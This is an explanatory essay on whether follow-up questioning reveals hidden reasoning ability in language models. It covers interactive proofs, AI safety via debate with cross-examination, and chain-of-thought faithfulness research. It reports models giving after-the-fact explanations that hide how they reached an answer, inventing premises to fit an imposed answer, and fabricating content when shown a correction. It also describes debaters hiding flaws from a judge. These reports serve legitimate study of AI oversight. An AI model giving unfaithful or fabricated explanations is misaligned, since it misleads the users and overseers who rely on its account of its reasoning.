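Pixton (2026), in *Large Language Models in Math*, reports a less successful attempt. A model produced a four-step proof whose first step contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on believable lemmas (intermediate results) with sketchy or incorrect justifications. Pixton spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to fix its arguments, then gave up and found a better argument to replace them.

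A follow-up isn't always necessary either, and the choice of model can matter more than the questioning. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist asked models to check a published proof with a known error. Gemini 3.5 Flash called the proof sound, and when the economist later gave it a link to the published correction, it made things up. In its first reply, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error, gave a counterexample and correctly proved the original statement.

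We can't tell from these reports how often questioning repairs a proof. Experts choose which conversations to write about and when to keep asking, and a success is more likely to attract attention than an abandoned attempt. Pixton similarly thinks that celebrated AI proofs obscure a low success rate on problems that people have reason to believe are hard. Each report also follows only one path through a conversation, so it doesn't show whether a fresh attempt or a better first prompt would have worked as well.

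### What expertise changes

Expert knowledge in the prompt can help a model considerably. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tested this with prompts that imitated different kinds of user, though no real students or experts took part. The model passed 9 of 40 proof tasks with the standard prompt and 9 with a "student" prompt that gave a general direction, such as looking for an invariant (a property that stays the same). It passed 22 with an "expert" prompt, which supplied much of the method by explaining how the problem was constructed and giving a strategy for solving it.

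Less specific guidance seems to have helped in *Vibe Reasoning* (2025), where GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro together solved an olympiad problem they had failed to solve on their own. The report describes all the human prompts as generic and free of mathematical content, but one suggested focusing on perfect squares, which is a mathematical hint. The models could also run code to test their ideas.

People without formal training can also get new mathematics from a model. Nature reported in 2026 that Liam Price, who had not attended university, used ChatGPT to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a strategy that surprised specialists.

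Expertise may matter more for judging the result. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a mathematician describes a theorem that a model proposed about the coefficients at the two ends of an interval. The proof looked believable, but the mathematician thought the theorem was too good to be true without a further condition, checked the proof carefully, and found a false claim. A reader without that background might not have suspected a problem.

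Proof-checking software can take over part of this work. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help complete computer-checked proofs about a program that manages memory. The proof checker could check each proof, but the experts still had to decide whether the statements matched what they intended and when to reject an assumption left over from an earlier version of the program.

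Expertise can help people give a model ideas it lacks and recognize bad arguments, but these studies don't show how much it improves the model's reasoning. To measure that, researchers could have experts and beginners question the same model about the same problems. Blind graders could then compare the model's arguments from before and after the questioning, with several graders for each argument because experts often disagree.

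## What the theory of interactive proofs says about questioning

A person who questions a model often has to judge an argument that they couldn't have written. Computer scientists have studied a formal version of this problem since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof. A prover makes a claim, and a verifier questions the prover before accepting or rejecting it. The prover can have unlimited computing power but may be dishonest. The verifier has limited computing power but can make random choices.

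An interactive proof is complete if an honest prover can, with high probability, get the verifier to accept a true claim. It is sound if no prover, whatever it replies, can get the verifier to accept a false claim except with a small probability, called the soundness error. This kind of soundness is a property of the questioning procedure rather than of a written argument, so a procedure can be sound even if the prover never writes an argument.

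### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one produces the other. The prover can show this in one message that lists the matching points, and the verifier can then compare the links. Nobody knows a written proof that is always this easy to check when the structures differ. The verifier can't easily settle the question alone either. *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) proves the best general bound so far on the running time, but that bound still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of points.

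With questions, the verifier can check the claim quickly:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the names of the points and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles, so both have six points and six links. After the shuffle, the prover can still follow the links from any point and check whether they lead back to it after six steps or three. But if both graphs were rings of six, a shuffled copy of one would look the same as a shuffled copy of the other. Even a prover with unlimited computing power could only guess, so it would answer correctly in all 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

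A prover that passes gives the verifier strong evidence that the graphs differ but doesn't explain how, because its 20 replies only name graphs. The prover can also pass using any method of telling the graphs apart, including a shortcut. If a language model passed, we would have good reason to trust its answer without having seen any argument for it.

### What the verifier gains

Some claims can be checked without questioning the person who makes them. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but if someone supplies a list, a computer only has to check 44,850 friendships. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A written proof that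 no such group exists is harder to give, because no single list of users can show it.

The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them takes far too long in practice. The search for 300 friends is one of them, since a computer can try one group at a time and reuse the same memory. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. This result, written IP = PSPACE, means that a verifier with little computing power can check even the claim that no such group exists, if it can question a powerful enough prover.

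The usual technique turns a claim about a huge number of cases into a series of claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 5 agree at no more than 5 points, so if the prover sends a false one, it will almost certainly fail when the verifier tests it at a point chosen at random from about 2⁶¹ values. Even over 400 rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most about 2,000/2⁶¹, which is less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

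No one has proved that the verifier in the graph example needs a prover. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and the verifier could compare the graphs by itself. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity.

### Why ordinary follow-ups have no such guarantee

The graph procedure works because the prover can't predict the verifier's choice. If the prover knew how each coin had landed, it could pass every round even with two identical graphs. If it knew the test point in advance, it could send a false polynomial that is correct at that point. Follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" and "Explain each step" are easy to predict, and a model can respond to them by defending its earlier answer. Kim and colleagues' interviewer asked less predictable questions about particular steps,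 but the model could see its own solution and restate it.

Repetition is also less powerful in ordinary conversation than in an interactive proof. Each round of the graph procedure uses a new coin toss, so the chance of cheating successfully halves with each round. No similar calculation exists for asking a model to think again 20 times. Althoubi found that a reasoning model's wrong answers to the same problem tend to match, so repeated questions may produce the same mistake again.

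The verifier's check is also exact, because it only compares the prover's reply with the verifier's coin toss. A follow-up question usually produces an explanation that someone has to judge, and graders often accept flawed ones, as Sun and colleagues found. If five graders each had an independent 50% chance of accepting a flawed argument, all five would accept it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But a circular argument with the right answer can mislead all five for the same reason, so adding graders may help much less than this calculation suggests.

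Finally, someone has to design the questions for a precisely stated problem and prove that they catch false claims. Choosing at random between ordinary questions isn't enough, because a model can answer them correctly from a faulty argument. In the violin problem, a user could toss a coin to decide whether to ask what happens to f₂ when the player clips on a mute or when the player takes one off, starting a new conversation each time. A model that always answered "down" would soon fail, but one that confused frequency with amplitude could pass every round, if the mute lowers the amplitude and removing it raises the amplitude again.

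The theory's guarantees also don't cover Yue and colleagues' exchanges with a judge, which only borrow the name "interactive proof".

### Debate and cross-examination

Most questions people ask a model have no exact procedure of this kind. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to look for errors. Both systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say must be tested in each setting.

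They explain the idea by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, although there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly says four from 0 to 7, she must say three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Her opponent, Bob, challenges the second half. She splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15. She then claims one prime among 12 and 13 and another among 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second claim, so Alice has to name the prime. If she says 15, the judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

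Each exchange halves the range, so about 100 exchanges are enough for a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The judge only has to add and subtract, and to test one number. Irving and colleagues show that debates like this can settle any problem in PSPACE with perfect play, even when the judge can do only quick calculations. They present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to achieve it.

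"AI Safety via Debate" also reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its claim, and 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one digit at the start. But neither player could lie about a pixel, whereas a language model can make a false statement at any step.

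With human judges, debaters can also exploit ambiguity. A debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10", and count 5 in both groups. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, looked for ways to get correct answers from experts in fields the questioner doesn't know, and cross-examination was one of the ideas that came out of this work. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, the system saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit the dispute.

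Cross-examination restores some of the unpredictability that the verifier's secret coin provides. A user could try something similar by asking about a model's claim in a new conversation, where the model can't see the dispute. But the new conversation also leaves out the reasoning that led to the claim, so a different explanation there may not contradict the original one.

### When nobody can find the flaw

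Cross-examination works less well when the debater doesn't know where its own argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano were able to build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string.

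To build such an argument, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They support this claim with another chosen in the same way, and so on. If the answer is wrong, some of these claims are probably false, but even the debater may not know which ones.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factors below some number *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows one of these claims is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to make a debate fail, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

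Checking steps at random helps little. If one step in a million is false, checking 1,000 of them has a 0.1% chance of finding it. Honest arguments can also be long. Two from the physics debates had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 steps and the doubts are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 55% (0.99⁶⁰).

The original theory avoided this problem by assuming that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic limits, we could trust only claims in a class called MA, where the prover sends a single written proof and the verifier checks it using coin tosses. By their analysis, debate between limited systems can establish only what a single written proof and a careful check could.

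Later work makes the limits less severe. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But these guarantees apply to formal protocols, and a user who receives a long argument in ordinary language still has to find the right step to question.

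### Language models as provers

In November 2026, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* tested whether language-model agents could act as provers. Forty of its 100 tasks required a real interactive proof, with a program as verifier. They came from six families:

- showing that two graphs have different structures
- proving the value of a sum over a huge number of inputs
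- proving the output of a large circuit
- showing that a circuit has at least a certain number of different outputs
- proving long logical formulas that combine "for every" and "there exists"
- proving that a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start

In the graph tasks, the verifier sent 24 shuffled graphs at once, so a model that guessed would pass about once in 16.8 million attempts. The agents could write and run code, but they had only ten minutes and one attempt per task. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24 of the 40 tasks, Claude 5 Opus passed 18 and Kimi K3 passed 3.

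The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Terra four sets of opening instructions for the same tasks, including the student and expert prompts mentioned earlier.

| Prompt | What it added | Tasks passed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing beyond the standard instructions | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical advice, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit | 14 |
| Student | A general direction for that kind of task | 9 |
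| Expert | How the particular problem was built, and a strategy for it | 22 |

The student prompt reduced the number of tasks on which the model lacked an adequate method from 24 to 18, but increased the number on which it had roughly the right approach and still failed from 7 to 13. The engineer prompt contained no mathematics, yet it led to five more passes. With the baseline prompt, the model made practical errors, such as sending a badly formed message or losing track of the exchange, on 45% of the tasks. A failed interactive proof can therefore reflect poor record-keeping as well as poor reasoning.

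Three runs with the standard instructions averaged 9.3 passes with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the jump to 22 is unlikely to be due to chance. But all four prompts came before the model began work, so the comparison doesn't show what a follow-up would have done after a failed attempt.

The pass rate measures neither accuracy nor the soundness rate. Every claim in the tasks was true, so a program that always answered "true" would have had perfect accuracy without proving anything. The researchers propose a version in which the agent tries to prove both a claim and its opposite, in separate sessions, and scores only if the verifier accepts exactly one. This would test whether the agent can find the right answer as well as prove it, but they haven't yet scored any models with it.

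## What a gain under follow-up shows about single-shot evaluations

If a model gives sound arguments for more problems after follow-ups than it did when asked once, the single-shot test seems to have hidden something. The reasoning behind that conclusion goes like this:

1. The model's soundness rate was higher after the follow-ups.
2. Only the questioning changed.
3. The questions drew on something the model already had and did not supply it themselves.
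4. The single-shot score therefore missed something about the model.

The apparent rise in soundness may come from the grading, because graders can be more lenient toward a long second reply than a short first one. A follow-up also gives the model another attempt and more room to write, so the questioning is never the only change. And a hint may supply a step the model didn't have before. Even if a study rules out these explanations, the single-shot test could have missed either of two very different things.

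### Unused ability and unsupported answers

If a model does better under follow-up, it may have had an ability that it didn't use in the single-shot test, so the test understated what it could do. Some of its right answers may also have had no sound argument behind them, so the test overstated how reliable it was. Both can be true of the same problem. If the model in the violin example answers "Why does f₂ in particular go down?" with the argument about added mass, it may have been able to give that argument at the start, but its original "down" was still lucky.

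A gain under follow-up counts only the arguments that a model repairs when questioned. If the model just repeats an inadequate argument, its answer is still unsupported but adds nothing to the gain. A model that never improves under questioning could therefore have more unsupported answers than one that improves a lot. To find these answers, researchers have to grade the model's first arguments.

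In the earlier invented example of 100 problems, 15 of the 60 right answers had unsound arguments. Suppose follow-up questions add 10 sound solutions. If all 10 are for answers that were already right, only 5 of those 15 answers still lack a sound argument. If all 10 are for answers that were wrong at first, the gain suggests that the model had ability it didn't use in its first attempt, but all 15 still lack a sound argument.

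Which finding matters more depends on how people will use the model. A mathematician who spends an afternoon questioning it might benefit from an ability that appears only after three more messages, but a program that calls it once and acts on the answer will not.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

Before crediting a gain to unused reasoning ability, researchers have to consider several other explanations. Each needs its own control.

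| Possible cause of the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| Extra attempts | Ask the original question several times in new conversations, and choose among the answers by vote |
| Extra computation | Allow a single-shot reply as many tokens as the whole conversation used |
| Information in the follow-up | Put the same information in the first prompt |
| Sound steps that the first reply left out | Ask for every step in the first prompt, and grade gaps separately from false steps |
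| An argument built to fit an answer already given | Compare explanations written before the answer with explanations written after it |
| A grader swayed by length or by the right answer | Hide the order of the replies and the answer key, and test the grader on padded versions of unsound arguments |

The controls for attempts and information are essential because resampling accounted for the whole gain in the graph-colouring experiment and hints can leak answers. Evaluations also need to control for computation, since replies can grow much longer. When Javaji and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-OSS-20B to elaborate on its mathematics solutions, the final versions were about 38 times as long as the first.

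In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with a row of dots, which gave the model more computation before it answered but no written steps to use. They concluded that extra computation alone probably didn't explain why written reasoning improves answers. But a follow-up lets the model write more reasoning, so the fair comparison is with a single-shot reply that is allowed to reason for just as long.

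Reasoning models can do this work before they reply. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted mistakes and irrelevant text into the reasoning traces of nine models, using problems that all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, but recovering could more than triple the length of the trace. If a single-shot test has a length limit that cuts such a model off early, a gain after follow-up questions may only show that the limit was too low.

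A first reply can also leave out steps that the model carried out. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to school arithmetic problems and, in one condition, made them answer immediately. One problem involves a weight bench that holds 1,000 pounds. The partial solution stops after calculating a 200-pound safety margin, and the model has to give the answer, 550, without writing the two remaining subtractions. Small models lost only about 10% of their accuracy when they had to leave out steps like these, and larger models generally lost less.

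A model's written steps can be wrong even when it has the right value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. A model might write that the longest side is 16, then use the correct length, 13, to get a perimeter of 30. The written argument is unsound, so if the model writes 13 throughout when asked to explain each step, its soundness score rises, although it evidently had the right value the first time.

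In such cases the argument does become sounder, and the user can check it. But the improvement is in how the argument is written, so it would be wrong to report that questioning made the model better at geometry.

A follow-up can also make a reply look more careful, which could mislead a grader just as length could. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 small open models. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of responses, compared with 3% to 15% for the other models, and they also expressed doubt more often. But text-only models were about 14 percentage points less accurate when their traces expressed doubt. Harder problems probably explain much of this, since the difference nearly vanished for a reasoning model when the researchers compared several attempts at the same problem.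 Either way, expressions of doubt are poor evidence that the argument is sound.

Nyandwi and colleagues also labelled right answers with wrong reasoning as "lucky guesses". The model's stated confidence matched the strength of its reasoning in about 96% of the sound text-only traces and 3% of the lucky guesses. This gap may overstate how well a mismatch between confidence and reasoning identifies unsupported answers, because GPT-4o assigned both labels and was given the correct answer. If it labelled the reasoning as weak, it would naturally also label a confident tone as unjustified.

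### Justifying an answer after the fact

When a user asks a model to explain its answer, the answer is already in the conversation. The model may write out the reasoning that led to it, solve the problem again, or construct an argument to fit the answer. Any of these can produce the same sound explanation.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a simple example from the internal activity of Anthropic's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the carrying method taught in school. That method is a sound argument for 95: 6 + 9 is 15, so the last digit is 5 and the 1 is carried, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. A grader would record an improvement from a bare answer to a well-argued one, even though the explanation did not describe how Claude had reached the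 answer.

Evidence that models justify answers in this way goes back to 2023. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues summarize, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a prompt's sample questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported whichever option the model had chosen and never mentioned its position.

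Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it, rewording it or replacing it with dots. In their example, the reasoning for 5! says that 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 is 100 instead of 120. If the model then answers 100, it is relying on the written reasoning, and if it answers 120, it must have another source. They found that the results varied widely between tasks and that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of them.

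In these tests, an unchanged answer is an unreliable sign of an unfaithful trace. A model may ignore a planted mistake because it noticed it, which is what a user would want. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several internal routes to an answer, so a step can contribute even if removing it doesn't change the answer. An edited trace may also be so unlike the model's own writing that the model's response is hard to interpret. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with a strong initial belief tended to give the same answer with and without a trace, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak.

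Later researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt and checked whether the model acknowledged using it. Barez and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a reasoning trace can be faithful without mentioning the suggestion. This seems right when a model reads the suggestion, checks it independently and writes down the check. The objection is less convincing when a model works backwards from the suggestion and invents steps that lead to it, as Anthropic observed in Claude.

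### When the written steps matter

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the written steps matter more when the model finds a problem hard. The experiments used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At different points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways: by using a probe to read its internal activity, by making it answer immediately, and by having another model read the trace so far.

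On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe could often identify the final answer long before a reader could. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident from the start, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together over DeepSeek-R1's trace. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS.

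Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when a model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization. They write in their summary that these occurred "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe showed large shifts in belief. The contrast was weaker for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, where such moments occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. So when a model expresses reconsideration, that is some evidence that the answer was in doubt, but far from proof.

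*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether a probe can predict the answers of five small models before the models write any reasoning. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe scored 0.998 on whether social behaviour was acceptable, where written reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and 0.778 on logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy from 78% to 89%.

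They then altered the models' internal activity to push them toward wrong answers. In some cases the models invented premises to support the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases the models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Both kinds of argument are unsound, and the invented premises show that a model can fit its reasoning to an answer imposed on it. The same intervention had little effect on the one reasoning model tested.

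Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Gemma-2-9B ended with a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Some of the answers marked wrong on the harder tasks were scoring mistakes, so these figures exaggerate the difference. A difference remained in a random sample checked by two people, where the rate was 24% on the harder tasks and zero on school arithmetic.

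The type of training matters too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that fewer than 18% of steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, compared with 74% to 88% for the reasoning model o4-mini on five of six tasks. But a longer or more effortful explanation isn't necessarily more faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour, but raising the reasoning effort improved these predictions only slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all for GPT-5.2.

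Most of these experiments examine the reasoning trace a model writes before its answer, whereas a follow-up explanation comes after the answer. Jia and Mu made the model continue its own text because, if asked for the answer in a new turn, it could have solved the problem again from the question. An ordinary follow-up also lets the model do this, so a sound second argument may be evidence that the model can solve the problem but not that its first answer had any support.

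A researcher can test for after-the-fact justification by comparing explanations a model gives before answering with those it gives afterward. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with questions about images. If the arguments are equally sound in both orders, already having an answer probably didn't produce the gain. A further test would be to present a wrong answer as the model's own and ask it to explain each step. A model that works the problem out again should find the mistake at least some of the time, while one that only justifies the answer it was given will defend it. Some models might also defend the answer out of deference, so the prompt should make clear that they can change it.

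Whether it matters that a justification came after the answer depends on what the user wants. Mathematicians often guess a result before they prove it, and this doesn't make the proof any weaker. Someone who needs a correct argument for this problem can check the text and ignore how the model produced it. But someone who wants to know how the model will do on the next problem needs to know whether it can find the answer by that argument, or only argue for an answer it reached some other way.

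### Dividing up a gain

The numbers in this example are invented. Graders score a model on the same 200 problems under five conditions. In the resampling condition, they score one of the solutions that reached the majority-vote answer. The three follow-up conditions start from the same first replies.

| Condition | Soundness rate | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot question | 45% | |
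| Resampling | 52% | 7 points |
| "Think again" | 54% | 2 points |
| "Explain each step" | 60% | 6 points |
| A hint | 70% | 10 points |

On the simplest reading, 7 of the 25 points come from extra attempts, 2 from reconsidering an earlier reply, 6 from writing out the steps and 10 from the information in the hint. If so, the hint's 10 points are evidence of no unused ability except the ability to use a hint. The 7 points from extra attempts show that the model can solve some problems on some attempts but not others. The 6 points from "Explain each step" could reflect better reasoning, steps the model had left unwritten, after-the-fact justification or a grader impressed by detail.

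It would help to add a condition in which the first prompt tells the model to explain each step. If the model scored 59% in that condition, a single-shot question would achieve 14 of the 15 points that this follow-up gained over the original test. The original shortfall would then be due mostly to the wording of the test question, and very little to the lack of a follow-up.

The 25 points could also be divided differently, because the model that received a hint was not also asked to explain each step. The best comparison for both follow-ups is "Think again", which gives the model an extra turn but no other help. Compared with that, the explanation request adds 6 points and the hint adds 16. The parts are then 7, 2, 6 and 16, which add up to 31 rather than 25, probably because some problems would be solved with either kind of help.

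To measure the overlap, the researchers would have to give the model both the explanation request and the hint. Suppose this raises the soundness rate from 54% with neither to 72%. The request then adds 6 points without the hint but only 2 with it, and the hint adds 16 points without the request but only 12 with it. Averaging each pair gives 4 points for the request and 14 for the hint, which add up to the full 18-point rise. This is a consistent way to divide the credit, but the averages don't show that each kind of help adds less when the other is present.

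Subtracting the resampling score has a similar problem. Resampling gains 7 points over the single-shot question and "Think again" gains 9, but they may have solved different problems. If so, luck explains fewer than 7 of the 9 points, and reconsidering did more than the 2-point difference suggests. But 2 points is only four problems out of 200. If "Think again" solved 24 problems that resampling missed, and resampling solved 20 that "Think again" missed, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 points, so the 2-point advantage could easily be chance.

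The table omits accuracy, so these numbers don't show how many right answers lacked support at first. Suppose accuracy was 60% on the single-shot question and 62% after "Explain each step". The share of right answers with sound arguments would then have risen from 75% to about 97%, and most of the newly sound arguments would probably have been for answers that were already right. In those cases it is hardest to tell better reasoning from unwritten steps, after-the-fact justification and lenient grading.

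### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should score both the answer and the argument at every turn. It should report how many problems have each combination of right or wrong answer and sound or unsound argument, and how many change combination between turns. It should also count missing steps separately from false ones, so that readers can see whether a follow-up completed the argument or corrected it.

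Researchers should count all the tokens in the follow-up conversation, including reasoning traces and the output of any model that gives hints, and allow the single-shot and resampling conditions the same total. If a follow-up contains an instruction or information, another single-shot condition should include it in the first prompt. Researchers should also fix the number of turns in advance or have a stopping rule that doesn't use the answer key.

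A program or a separate group of graders can check the final answers against the key. The graders who judge the arguments should not see the key or the turn number. They should receive the replies in random order, with apologies and references to earlier messages removed. At least two people should independently grade a sample of the arguments, and the published results should include how often they agreed.

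If a language model does the rest of the grading, its instructions should be public, because small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. Jia and Mu had a model judge whether continuations that recovered from a planted error had silently ignored it or openly corrected it. The share it labelled as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how the instructions were worded. Two people who had not seen the model's labels agreed with each other on 97% of a sample of 500 continuations, and their judgments showed which wording came closest to a human reading.

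A better soundness score is not enough to show that follow-ups changed how the model reasons. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a trace to explain a model's behaviour also report tests of whether the trace is faithful. For follow-ups, those tests should cover the first reply as well as the later ones, because a later explanation could faithfully describe a new solution without showing how the model reached its original answer.
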